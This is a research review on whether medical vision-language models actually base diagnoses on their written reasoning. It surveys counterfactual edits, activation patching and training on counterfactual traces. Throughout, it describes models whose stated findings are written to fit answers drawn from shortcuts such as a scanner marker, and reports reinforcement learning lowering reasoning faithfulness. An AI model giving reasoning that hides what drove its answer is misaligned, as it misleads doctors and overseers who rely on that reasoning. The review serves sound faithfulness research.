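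MedGemma gave slightly less weight to text attributed to the student than to text attributed to the senior radiologist. LLaVA-Med treated those two alike but gave less weight to text that the prompt described as the model's own. It adopted the implied answer 16.0% of the time under that label, compared with 73.5% when the same text was placed where its own reasoning would go. So telling a model "you previously found this" is a poor substitute for forced continuation.

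Replacing the scan with a grey picture raised the share of changed answers from 55.9% to 68.3% for MedGemma, so the scan had been keeping the edited text from changing some of its answers. For LLaVA-Med the share rose only from 36.3% to 38.7%. With no scan, and with text that implied the opposite, LLaVA-Med still gave its baseline answer about 61% of the time. Neither the image nor the edited reasoning can explain that. The wording of the question, or a tendency to give one particular answer, is a more likely cause, especially as LLaVA-Med's baseline answers to yes-or-no questions were only 57.2% correct. Its high decoupling rate under re-prompting therefore doesn't show that it relied on the scan over the text.

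**Laterality.** Under forced continuation, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of edits to whether a finding was present but only 17.2% of edits to which side it was on. MedGemma followed 74.3% of presence edits and 47.4% of side edits. The side figures come from only 29 items for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, but laterality also scored lowest of the seven clinical details for both models under re-prompting. This weakness is not visible in an overall score, and it matters because confusing left and right can lead to treatment on the wrong side of the body.

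The model may have scored high on presence by copying the answer from the edited reasoning. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 10.7 words, and one example reads "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, this sentence already contains the answer, so editing the sentence also edits the answer. Lanham and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their paraphrasing test. Their model almost always stated its answer at the end of its reasoning, so they reworded only the beginning and let the model write the rest. Edits to presence made up 285 of LLaVA-Med's 479 eligible items under forced continuation, so its score of 73.5% is weak evidence of whether it can reason from several findings to a diagnosis.

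### Using the reasoning or deferring to it

The edited text usually contradicts the scan, so a model that follows it may change a correct answer. When Bhowal and colleagues re-prompted MedGemma with edited reasoning, its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 47.6%, and it changed 172 of the 374 answers it had got right. These changes raise the Mediation Faithfulness Score because the answers changed as the edited text implied they should.

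Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, used a similar intervention but treated resistance to it as the good result. They placed one false statement at the start of a model's reasoning, for example that a black cap was red, and let the model continue. They tested ten open VLMs on photographs, charts and mathematics problems, none of them medical. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly both on its own and after a true statement.

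On photographs, the models gave the correct answer 50% of the time after a false statement, compared with 94% after a sentence with no factual content. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the image with a written description of the scene, accuracy after a false statement rose to 86%. The models were therefore much better at checking their reasoning against text than against a picture. Even on photographs where the model had been more than 99% confident of the right answer, accuracy after a false statement was only 47.5%, so misreading the photographs does not explain the difference.

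A model that recovers in this test behaves like one that CoT-Mediate would class as decoupled. The two studies rate this behaviour differently because they examine different links. Lyu and colleagues want the image to correct the text, whereas CoT-Mediate deliberately breaks the link from image to findings and tests only whether the answer follows the text. Bhowal and colleagues also built a stage to check whether the original findings were visible in the scan, but left it out of this study.

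A high Mediation Faithfulness Score therefore has at least two possible explanations. The model may normally base its answers on findings it has read from the scan, or it may follow any text in that position. The second tendency also occurs in text-only agents. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gave such agents most of the reasoning from a different decision. Their preferred action matched the transplanted reasoning in 68.9% of cases, even though their own prompt had led them to another action.

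Deferring to written reasoning is also different from deferring to a user, so a test of one cannot replace a test of the other. When Lyu and colleagues moved the false sentence from the reasoning into the user's prompt, recovery on photographs rose from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL-A3B but fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B.

This ambiguity makes it harder to compare models before and after training. Lyu and colleagues trained two models on examples that checked a false statement against the image and corrected it. Across all three kinds of task, recovery rose from 61.1% to 88.4% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 70.3% to 85.2% for MiMo-VL-7B. If counterfactual traces taught a medical model to check its findings in the same way, its Mediation Faithfulness Score might fall even as its diagnoses became better grounded. Training that makes answers depend more on the reasoning steps could also raise the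 score of a model that invents its findings.

### Checking that the reasoning and the answer agree

Sometimes a model writes reasoning that supports one answer and then gives another. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) treats this as unfaithful even when the final answer is right. Its benchmark contains 7,186 text problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and legal decisions. Each problem comes with a flawed argument for a wrong answer, which the researchers insert at the start of the model's reasoning. They count only cases where the argument opposes the model's original position.

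For an original response *o* and a response *o′* after the insertion, the model is faithful on that problem if

χ(*o*) = 1, χ(*o′*) = 1 and κ(*o*, *o′*) = 1

Here χ is 1 if the response takes the same position in its reasoning and its answer, or explains why it changes position. κ is 1 if the inserted argument changes either the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer. OpenAI's o3 model identified the positions, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators.

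Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of responses were unfaithful by this definition. Models most often failed by becoming inconsistent after the insertion, for example by accepting the flawed argument and then returning to the original answer without acknowledging the change. Lyu and colleagues found the same inconsistency in VLMs. In 742 of the 2,914 cases where the reasoning reached the false answer, the model still gave the correct one as its final answer. A doctor reading such a response might find an argument for pneumonia followed by a diagnosis of oedema.

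RFEval's definition counts a response as unfaithful if the model openly identifies the flaw and returns to its original answer, even though the text explains what happened. Such a response is consistent, but κ is 0 because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. This weakness affects the overall result less than it might, because failures on κ were less common than inconsistency.

Han and colleagues also compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models at different stages of training.

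| Training | MiMo-7B faithful | Olmo-3-7B faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered faithfulness by 13.7 points in one model family and 10.5 in the other. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model barely changed MiMo's faithfulness, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning always reduces faithfulness. The share of usable problems varied from 54% to 74% across the MiMo versions, so the rows are not based on exactly the same problems.

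Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards are the cause, because they mostly depend on the format and on whether the answer is correct. In their results, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09 after they controlled for differences between models and tasks.

### Changing the model's internal state

Editing text can also overstate how much a model used its original reasoning, because the model may reread the altered words and adjust. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text editing with activation patching, which changes the numbers inside a model while leaving the visible text alone. In the test puzzles, a text-only model followed a chain of made-up facts. At the point where the model stated one step, the researchers replaced its internal activity with that from a run in which the step had a different value.

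For Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted new answer 88.2% of the time, and patching did so 76.9% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the patching technique, which worked only 83% of the time even on the original fact in the prompt. But the gap was widest, at 20 points, on the shortest puzzles. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating scores from text editing as upper bounds. The same applies to forced continuation, so LLaVA-Med's 73.5% looks more like an upper bound than an estimate.

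Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked instead whether a model's reasoning involves the same internal concepts as its direct answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. In five text-only models and on four datasets, they found the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. They then removed these shared features and measured how much less likely the answer became:

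Δp = P(ŷ | *r*) − P(ŷ | *r′*)

where ŷ is the model's answer, *r* is its internal state just as it answers directly, and *r′* is the same state without the shared features. Removing the same number of other features had almost no effect, so the shared features did matter.

However, the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Among examples with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In individual cases, Wang and colleagues also found influential features that the written reasoning never mentioned.

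A medical model's concept of an enlarged heart could likewise be active both while it reasons and while it diagnoses, without determining the diagnosis. The test never edits the written reasoning, so its limitation differs from CoT-Mediate's. A large Δp shows that a direct answer depends on features that are also active after reasoning, but not that any particular sentence influenced the answer.

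### When the reasoning and the action both follow the image

Researchers can test both links on the same system by using driving models. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) studies four models that take in camera images, write a reason for a manoeuvre and then produce a path for the car. The path corresponds to the diagnosis in a medical model.

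The researchers first edited the reasoning and measured how far the path moved, beyond any movement that a paraphrase caused. They then compared this with how far the path moved when they blanked every camera. For Alpamayo-1.5, edits that changed the stated decision moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking did. For AutoVLA and ORION, such edits moved it only about 3% as far on average, while deleting the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless text moved it about 16% as far. Those two models needed some text in that position, but its content hardly affected the path. The percentages are low partly because blanking every camera is such a drastic change.

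Alpamayo-1.5 also complicates the findings from RFEval. It differs from Alpamayo-R1 only in that it received reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, yet it was more sensitive to the content of its reasoning. Negating the stated decision moved its path 18% as far as blanking the cameras did, compared with 3% for Alpamayo-R1. This test measures only whether the path depends on the text, while RFEval also requires consistency, so both results could hold. Together, they show that reinforcement learning does not always weaken the link between reasoning and output.

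Next, Manalu and colleagues removed from the camera images an object that the reasoning had named, such as a stopped truck, and ran three of the models again. The new reasoning never treated the missing object as present, so the text followed the image. The path sometimes changed too, but it did not always match the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would move right around a truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would move left to avoid another vehicle, but its path stayed nearly the same. The researchers give examples of such disagreements but no overall rate.

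In 155 unedited scenes where Alpamayo-1.5's stated reasoning was to go left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71. This may exaggerate the disagreement, since many of its manoeuvres are slight nudges and a bend in the road could carry the car the other way.

In 187 of 202 scenes, AutoVLA's path ended on the side stated in its reasoning, but changing the content of that reasoning barely moved the path. This is probably because the cameras and route instructions shape both the text and the path. Similarly, if someone removed the septal lines from a film, a medical VLM might stop mentioning them and change its diagnosis, even if the diagnosis didn't depend on the written findings.

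## Writing reasoning about an alternative diagnosis for a model to learn from

Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *DiagLoop*, want to teach a text-only model to diagnose as an expert does. Given a possible cause, the expert asks which signs should follow from it and checks them against the case. The expert then separates similar causes by the signs that should differ. Zhang and colleagues apply this to industrial faults as well as diseases. Someone writing counterfactual training examples for radiographs can follow the same steps.

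1. **Choose an alternative that is easy to confuse with the right diagnosis.** Pneumonia is a good alternative to pulmonary oedema because the two share signs. A broken rib would be a poor one, since ruling it out teaches nothing about reading opacities.
2. **Name the findings that separate the two.** Septal lines point towards oedema, and consolidation in one segment points towards pneumonia.
3. **State what the film would show under each diagnosis**, keeping everything else about the patient the same.
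4. **Check the film** for each of those findings.
5. **Conclude**, or say that the film leaves both diagnoses open.

A single sign is rarely enough for the second step. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* therefore prompts a language model for groups of related facts that support a diagnosis, then has it change only those facts. Sometimes a single detail is enough, though. *MedEinst* (2026) contains pairs of written cases with the same symptoms. In one pair, the patient's history includes a collapsed lung in the first case and a blood clot in a deep vein in the second, which changes the right diagnosis. A trace that contrasted the symptoms in those two cases would miss the difference in history.

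The third step is about this particular patient, so copying a textbook list can lead to mistakes. An enlarged heart usually favours oedema over pneumonia. But our patient has known heart failure, so the heart would probably be large even if pneumonia were causing the breathlessness.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a model writing this reasoning may contradict medical facts, omit necessary evidence or support a similar cause equally well. They choose the cause first and have a "teacher" model write the observations and reasoning that should follow, because they expect this to be more reliable than asking it to diagnose. A separate checker compares the result with written clinical guidelines and accepts it only if the reasoning explicitly excludes the relevant alternatives. This works for invented cases. With a real radiograph, the findings are already fixed and no guideline lists them, so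 the fourth step needs someone who can read the image.

### Two traces for the same film

Here is a counterfactual trace for the oedema case beside an ordinary one. Each has 102 words.

| Counterfactual trace | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|
| This film could show pulmonary oedema or pneumonia. The air bronchogram in the right upper lobe could occur in either. The large heart also decides little, because a patient with known heart failure would probably have one even with pneumonia. If this were pneumonia, I would expect patchy consolidation or an ill-defined opacity in one segment, without septal lines. If it were oedema, I would expect septal lines and, in a more advanced case, opacities spreading from the centre on both sides. The film shows septal lines and batwing opacities, and no separate segmental consolidation. Pulmonary oedema is the more likely diagnosis. | This is a chest radiograph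 of a breathless patient with known heart failure. The heart is enlarged. Septal lines are visible, which suggests that fluid has collected in the partitions of the lung. Opacities spread from the centre of the chest on both sides in a batwing pattern. There is an air bronchogram in the right upper lobe, where air-filled airways stand out against opaque lung. Together, the large heart, the septal lines and the central opacities on both sides are typical of fluid that builds up in the lungs when the heart is failing. The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary oedema. |

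Both traces mention the history, the heart, the septal lines, the batwing opacities and the air bronchogram. The counterfactual trace also identifies which of these facts do not help, and notes that a finding is absent.

The trace opens with both diagnoses because a model writes from left to right. If the trace began "the main alternative to oedema is pneumonia", the model would commit to oedema before mentioning any finding.

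The two sentences that begin with "If" make up 42 of the trace's 102 words. They could appear unchanged in the trace for any film where the choice is between oedema and pneumonia, so a model can memorise them. Only the 13-word sentence that begins "The film shows" reports the check that decides between the diagnoses.

Some existing training data has parts of this structure, such as the CRMed dataset from *When Models Learn to Ask Why*. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) trains a model to reason like a radiologist, including about the alternatives it considered. Expert radiologists who read that model's full reasoning felt more confident and finished their reports sooner. But reasoning could help readers in these ways even if it had no influence on the model's findings.

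### Who writes the reasoning

Radiologists or a language model can write the reasoning traces, and the language model is often given the right answer. Three projects measured how different kinds of written reasoning affect a medical VLM, but none compared counterfactual traces with ordinary ones.

**Experts thinking aloud.** For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recruited 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. Each talked through chest radiographs while tracing the relevant regions with a cursor. This produced 103,592 reasoning traces, with a median length of 117 words and a median time of 5.3 minutes. The instructions asked for sources of uncertainty, such as how the reader told consolidation from collapsed lung, so some traces probably compare the diagnosis with an alternative, but the study did not test those traces separately.

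The team then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on the same images with different text. They tested each copy on 600 films, half of them normal, from two other collections. In a separate test, they blacked out the part of the film that showed a disease and counted how often the model still reported the disease.

| Training text | Correct on normal films | Correct on abnormal films | Correct overall | Still reported the disease after blacking out |
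|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert traces | 55.7% | 49.0% | 52.3% | 6% |
| Radiology reports | 49.3% | 51.7% | 50.5% | not tested |
| Traces written by GPT 5.2 | 33.0% | 17.0% | 25.0% | not tested |
| None (original model) | 76.3% | 4.3% | 40.3% | 19.6% |

Expert traces beat GPT 5.2's by 27 points, but they barely beat ordinary reports, and the confidence intervals for expert traces and ordinary reports overlap almost completely. The 27-point gap is therefore weak evidence that reasoning helps more than a plain description of the findings.

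The overall figures also don't show how the two models differed on the two diseases from our example. In one collection, with about 25 films of each disease, the model trained on reports identified 80% of the pneumonias and none of the oedemas. The model trained on expert traces identified 40% of the pneumonias and 46% of the oedemas.

The fall from 19.6% to 6% after blacking out is encouraging evidence of visual grounding. But Sharma and colleagues did not run this test on the models trained on reports or synthetic traces, so further training on these films might have had the same effect regardless of the text. And when they supplied no image, every model they tried still described disease every time.

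Experts also have limits as teachers, because they don't always agree on a diagnosis. Readers agreed well about oedema (0.71 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less about pneumonia (0.30). Two radiologists writing a trace for the same film could easily disagree about whether the alternative diagnosis was the right one.

**Models given the correct answer.** *OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) built questions from figures in biomedical publications. A medical VLM drafted an explanation from the image, the publication's text about it, the question and the correct answer. GPT-5-mini edited the draft, and GPT-5 rejected any example whose claims lacked support or whose reasoning did not justify the answer. This gave about 196,000 examples, which the team combined with 250,000 from existing datasets.

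These traces are similar to the ordinary one above. The researchers told the editor not to reason mainly by eliminating options, and told GPT-5 to reject traces that relied mainly on elimination. They also told the editor not to reveal that it had been given the answer, so the finished text reads as though the reasoning led to the answer.

Supervised fine-tuning on the whole collection raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 49.6% to 58.8%. Nearly half of that gain came from the team's own benchmark, where accuracy rose from 47.1% to 77.4%. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same questions and answers without the reasoning traces, so it can't show how much the traces contributed.

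Baghbanzadeh and colleagues also scored the reasoning against checklists drawn from the reference traces. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model scored 65.2% for describing findings in the image, compared with 34.3% for the original model. They then replaced every image with a blank one.

| | Correct answers | Score for describing findings |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, real images | 47.1% | 34.3% |
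| Trained model, real images | 78.5% | 65.2% |
| Trained model, blank images | 58.9% | about 39% |

The researchers reasonably cite the drop as evidence that their benchmark requires the image. But the trained model did better on both measures with blank images than the original model did with real ones, so some of what it learned to write about the image must come from the wording of the question and the options.

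*S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tied each reasoning step to a place in the image. Three doctors drew boxes on about 12,000 brain scan slices, described what they saw there, graded it on standard scales, and classified each slice as showing no, mild or moderate dementia. Models learned to write all four steps in that order.

One medical VLM, ExGra-Med, classified 49.4% of the test slices correctly when trained only on the final answers, and 60.4% when trained on the doctors' reasoning. Medical models trained on reasoning written by GPT-4.1, which was also given the answer, scored 4 to 5 points lower than those trained on the doctors' reasoning. Some of GPT-4.1's reasoning described lesions that were not there. The test slices came from only nine patients, so these gaps could be quite different in another group.

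Le-Duc and colleagues then gave ExGra-Med some of the correct steps and let it write the rest. Correct boxes raised accuracy by about 2 points, and correct boxes and descriptions together raised it to 99%. Of the three projects, this comes closest to intervening on the reasoning, and it suggests that the answer follows the written findings closely once the findings are right. The model's weaker step was getting the findings from the image. However, the doctors' descriptions may nearly state the class, and the researchers did not test whether the answer would also follow wrong descriptions.

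### How learning the text could change the answer

In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts the diagnosis after seeing the correct findings from the example. If those findings distinguish the two diseases, the easiest way to predict the diagnosis is to infer it from them. Training would then make the diagnosis depend more on the stated findings, and the 99% result is consistent with that.

A counterfactual trace might do this better than an ordinary one because it has to include findings that distinguish the two diseases. Suppose a trace mentions only the air bronchogram before concluding that the patient has oedema. That finding fits both diseases, so the model must get the diagnosis from somewhere else, such as the request form. "Septal lines and no segmental consolidation" is enough to tell the two diseases apart, a property Jia and colleagues call sufficiency.

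The link from image to findings could also improve. To predict "septal lines" for one film and "segmental consolidation" for another, a model needs information that differs between the films, which it can get from the appearance of the lungs. Pairs of similar cases strengthen this effect, because a feature that stays the same across a pair cannot predict what changes. Zhang and colleagues write families of cases that differ in one cause or one condition at a time, and altered images apply the same idea to radiographs. In both methods, though, much of the benefit comes from the choice of cases, and ordinary traces written for the same cases might help just as much.

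### How a model could learn only the text

The training loss depends on how well the model predicts the words in the example, whatever information it uses. A model that has already chosen oedema because of "known heart failure" can predict that the trace will mention septal lines, since traces for oedema usually do. It can also recite what pneumonia would look like. In that case, it would produce the whole counterfactual trace after choosing the answer.

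A student model trained on a teacher's reasoning also may not use that reasoning to make its own diagnoses. When the teacher is a language model that was given the answer before it wrote the trace, the trace doesn't even record how the teacher reached that answer. Traces written by experts may partly share this problem, because Sharma and colleagues let radiologists open the original report after about two minutes with each film.

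More direct evidence comes from another model in the same study, trained on the expert traces together with the positions the radiologists had marked. Adding the positions raised accuracy from 52.3% to 62.7%. The researchers then used Grad-CAM to draw heat maps of the regions that influenced the model's output. The average correlation between these maps and the radiologists' marks was 0.083 without the positions and −0.004 with them. Xiong and colleagues found that attribution methods often miss the region that matters, so heat maps are imperfect evidence. Still, accuracy rose without any sign that the model had learned to rely on the regions the experts marked.

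Experiments on text go further by breaking the connection between the reasoning and the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find the shortest path through a maze. Each training example contained the steps of a standard search algorithm, followed by the path. In one version, the researchers swapped the steps between mazes, so each maze came with steps from a different one. Models trained on the swapped steps solved about as many mazes as models trained on correct steps, and did better on unfamiliar types of maze. Even the models trained on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps and then gave the right path.

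*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports a similar result for two small language models fine-tuned to answer questions. Training on correct answers paired with incorrect reasoning still produced strong answers. Training on correct reasoning gave competitive answer accuracy and made the models' own reasoning more accurate. Better reasoning in the training examples can therefore improve the reasoning a model writes without much improving its answers.

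Le-Duc and colleagues report a medical result that supports the same conclusion. When they trained ExGra-Med with boxes taken from other images, accuracy fell from 60.4% to 55.4%, and when they left the boxes out, it fell to 44.4%. They conclude that accurate boxes matter, and the five-point loss supports this. But accuracy was still 11 points higher with misplaced boxes than with none.

These results show that a model can benefit from reasoning with incorrect content, but not that a medical VLM will ignore correct content. The maze models were trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained VLM already associates septal lines with oedema and may be able to use the phrase after generating it.

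### A marker that agrees with the disease in 90 films out of 100

Suppose a hospital's portable scanner prints a small marker on its films, and staff mostly use that scanner for patients who turn out to have oedema. Among 100 films, 50 show oedema and 50 show pneumonia. The marker appears on 45 of the oedema films and 5 of the pneumonia films, so a model that diagnosed oedema whenever the marker was present and pneumonia whenever it was absent would be right in 90 cases.

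Suppose one model bases its diagnosis on the marker and then writes findings to match, while another bases its diagnosis on septal lines and consolidation, which it identifies without error. On the 90 agreeing films, both can write identical counterfactual traces and give the same correct answer. Every finding they mention is present, so a radiologist who compared the traces with these films could not tell which model used the marker.

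On the other 10 films, the first model gives the wrong diagnosis and describes findings that are absent. The table adds a third model, which also reads the findings but misreads one film in ten.

| | Answers from the marker | Reads the findings perfectly | Reads the findings with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 90 agreeing films | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Correct on the 10 disagreeing films | 0 | 10 | 9 |
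| Correct overall | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Answers that change when someone reverses the marker on all 100 films | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third models have the same overall accuracy, and the model that relies on the marker looks better on the agreeing films. To find out which model uses the findings, researchers must examine the disagreeing films separately or intervene on the marker. A random sample of 20 films from this hospital would have about a 12% chance of including no disagreeing films.

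Training does not reliably favour the better model either. Consider the first word that reveals which diagnosis a trace supports, such as "septal" in the example above. If a model predicts the right word with accuracy *p*, and its confidence matches its accuracy, its average loss on that word is

−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Relying on the marker gives *p* = 0.9 and a loss of 0.33. If septal lines are hard to see and looking for them gives *p* = 0.85 and a loss of 0.42, training would favour the marker or a mixture of the two. The counterfactual wording does not change the calculation, because the "If" sentences are the same for every film and the marker predicts "septal lines" as well as it predicts "oedema".

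The choice of intervention also matters, because the model might use the marker to choose its findings and then work out the diagnosis from its own text. If researchers edited those findings, its diagnosis would change to match, just as a causally grounded model's would. Reversing the marker in the image would still reveal the model's reliance on it.

### Valid counterfactuals and faithful explanations

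A model's ability to say what would change a diagnosis is worth measuring separately. Purkayastha and colleagues gave each of six language models 150 written medical exam questions. For each question, the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified different answer correct, then answer the changed question. The researchers counted an attempt as valid if the model switched to the specified answer and the change was plausible and limited.

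Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. In one of them, a model raised a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which raised the right dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In an invalid attempt, a model changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman, and the answer stayed the same.

A model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it could produce valid counterfactuals. MedGemma 27B answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly and produced valid counterfactuals 63.3% of the time. A version of DeepSeek R1 answered 81.6% correctly but produced valid counterfactuals 10.0% of the time.

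The failures show what can go wrong when a language model writes counterfactual traces. In 385 of the 672 invalid attempts, the change was plausible but did not alter the answer. The equivalent error in a trace would be citing a finding to distinguish two diagnoses when it doesn't. Another 175 attempts changed too much, and 104 restated the target answer without changing the clinical facts. Two of the six tested models also judged plausibility, and no clinicians checked their judgements, so the exact rates are uncertain.

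Purkayastha and colleagues distinguish this ability from faithfulness, which they define only as the cited facts supporting the model's current answer. A model can also have either one without the other under Jacovi and Goldberg's stricter definition of faithfulness. The model that relies on the scanner marker could correctly explain that segmental consolidation without septal lines would favour pneumonia, yet that explanation would leave out the marker. Another model might base its diagnosis on septal lines and report this truthfully, but be unable to describe what pneumonia would have looked like.

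## Results from models trained on written counterfactual reasoning

No published study appears to have trained one copy of a medical VLM on counterfactual traces and another on ordinary traces, then edited each model's reasoning to see whether its diagnoses changed to match. The closest study, from 2023, used small text-only models. Three newer medical projects have trained models on some form of counterfactual text, but they mostly measured accuracy. They use "counterfactual" to mean different things, and none of their training text quite matches the oedema trace described earlier.

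### Following a rationale to a different answer

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to train a small "student" model to base its answers on the reasoning it writes. They gave a larger "teacher" model general-knowledge questions with the correct answers, and it wrote a rationale for each. The student learned to write the rationale and then the answer. They expected this ordinary training not to be enough, because a student that can guess the answer from the question may learn the rationale and the answer as two separate tasks.

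So they also had the teacher argue for a wrong answer as if it were right. The student received the question with this misleading rationale and learned to give the wrong answer. The extra loss was

L = −Σ log P(t_i | q, r′, t_<i)

where q is the question, r′ is the misleading rationale, and the sum runs over the tokens t_i of the wrong answer. The student did not learn to write r′, only to follow it. Because the same question now came with two rationales and two answers, the student had to use the rationale to get both right.

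Wang and colleagues compared students trained with and without this extra loss on four sets of questions, averaging five runs. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the rationales of students trained with the extra loss were more helpful to a separate model in predicting the student's answers. Correcting the rationales also led to a larger improvement in the more faithful students' answers, which suggests that their answers depended on the text.

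This is the best evidence that counterfactual training can strengthen the link from reasoning to answer, but a rationale that simply states the answer would also raise the prediction score.

The method would also be risky with images, because a radiograph contains evidence that a misleading rationale can contradict. This is less of a problem in Wang and colleagues' tasks, where the question does not contain the knowledge needed to answer it. The equivalent training would show a model a radiograph with septal lines, supply the sentence "there is consolidation in one segment", and reward the answer "pneumonia". That would make the model's answer depend more on the stated findings by teaching it to disregard the radiograph.

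Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, used the same kind of loss in FRODO, a system of two small text-only models. The first learns through preference optimisation to write correct reasoning rather than counterfactual or irrelevant reasoning. The second learns to answer from the reasoning it receives, even when that reasoning is counterfactual and leads to a wrong answer. Another loss is meant to make the correct answer depend on the correct reasoning.

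FRODO was 2 to 3 points more accurate than standard supervised fine-tuning. Its robustness score, based on how answers changed when the researchers inserted counterfactual reasoning, improved by 4.5%. That test closely resembles the training, so some of the improvement may come from practice. FRODO's rationales also did better on the prediction measure that Wang and colleagues used. But FRODO differs from standard fine-tuning in several ways, so these results do not isolate the effect of the counterfactual examples.

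Paul and colleagues also found that, among the existing models they tested, those with instruction tuning or earlier training on chains of thought tended to rely more on the reasoning they received. This suggests that ordinary reasoning data can help, so a fair test of counterfactual traces needs a comparison model trained on ordinary traces.

More recently, Jia and colleagues tried to strengthen the same link in text models without counterfactual text. They changed the updates in reinforcement learning to discourage models from going directly from prompt to answer, for example by masking some of the model's attention. This made shortcuts easier to see in the reasoning and improved scores on the team's general measures of faithfulness. In some settings, it also made models less likely to follow a wrong hint.

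### Writing an error and then correcting it

MedCausalX, the medical VLM in *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, learned from images as well as text. Its developers started with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general-purpose open model, and built the CRMed dataset to train it. CRMed has 89,342 medical images, 38.5% of them chest X-rays, and 267,128 reasoning samples, whose chains average 4.2 steps.

The reasoning goes from anatomy (A) to pathology (P) to diagnosis (Y). With I for the image and q for the question, the developers write this as

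p(Y, P, A | I, q) = p(A | I, q) × p(P | A, I, q) × p(Y | A, P, I, q)

For the patient with oedema, A might be a box around part of the lung, P the septal lines inside it, and Y the diagnosis of oedema.

This formula sets the order of the text but does not make the diagnosis depend on the findings. It is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any model, including one that relies on a shortcut. The last term includes the image and the question, so the model can base the diagnosis on either one without using the findings. The developers also describe a causal model in which the image affects the diagnosis only through the anatomy and pathology, apart from some background factors, but their training does not enforce that restriction.

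Each training example contains a flawed chain, then a correct chain, then the diagnosis. One special token opens the first analysis and another opens the check. The developers made the flaws by altering annotations in two ways:

- **Anatomy:** they moved or resized the box around a structure.
- **Pathology:** they kept the region but paired it with the wrong pathology.

The changes to the boxes are small. A box can shift by up to 50 pixels, but its intersection over union with the original must stay above 0.7, so a square box 200 pixels wide could move sideways by only about 35 pixels. The altered pathology is closer to a counterfactual trace because the example contrasts a wrong finding with the right one. But the flawed chain presents the wrong finding as true instead of explaining what the film would show if another diagnosis were correct.

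This format teaches the model to write an error before correcting it. The model may have identified the right finding from the start and written the error only because its training examples contained one. A doctor would naturally read the first chain as the model's initial conclusion and the second as a revision, and in that case would be misled.

In all four sample outputs in the supplement to *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, the first analysis already supports the final answer, and the check then confirms that answer with small changes to the boxes. When asked how many lungs a chest radiograph shows, the model writes two long paragraphs before answering "2", which it could have guessed without the image. In the sample closest to a counterfactual trace, the model rules out bowel, blood vessels and ovarian masses before confirming that a scan shows a uterus.

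Training had three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model learned to reproduce the flawed and corrected chains.
2. **Preference optimisation:** the developers collected the model's errors and found the first step in each that differed too much from the reference. They then trained the model to prefer the correct continuation from that step.
3. **Reinforcement learning:** the model made eight attempts at each question and received rewards for the right answer, the right format and "causal consistency".

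For a chain of n steps, the consistency reward was

R = [1 / (n − 1)] × Σ Cons(s_i, s_{i+1})

where Cons is 1 if GPT-4o judged that one step followed validly from the last and that any correction fixed the problem, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o was judging consistency between steps, not whether those steps produced the answer. If a model chose oedema because of the request form and then wrote a sound argument from septal lines, it could still earn the full reward.

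The main comparison is with MedVLM-R1, another medical reasoning model fine-tuned from the same base model. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

| | MedVLM-R1 | MedCausalX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.1% | 81.2% |
| Hallucination rate | 47.1% | 36.4% |

The hallucination rate is the share of things a model mentions that are absent from both the image and the reference. It fell by much more than accuracy rose, which suggests MedCausalX describes images more accurately, but more than a third of what it mentioned was still in neither the image nor the reference. MedCausalX also scored 57.4% on three unfamiliar sets of questions, compared with 49.1% for MedVLM-R1. Shortcuts often fail on new data, so this is indirect evidence that MedCausalX relies on them less.

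The developers removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. They scored these versions on writing chest X-ray reports and locating the relevant regions, so the results do not show how each part affected diagnosis. BLEU-1 measures how many individual words a generated report shares with the radiologist's.

| Version | BLEU-1 | Region accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 37.2 | 81.1% |
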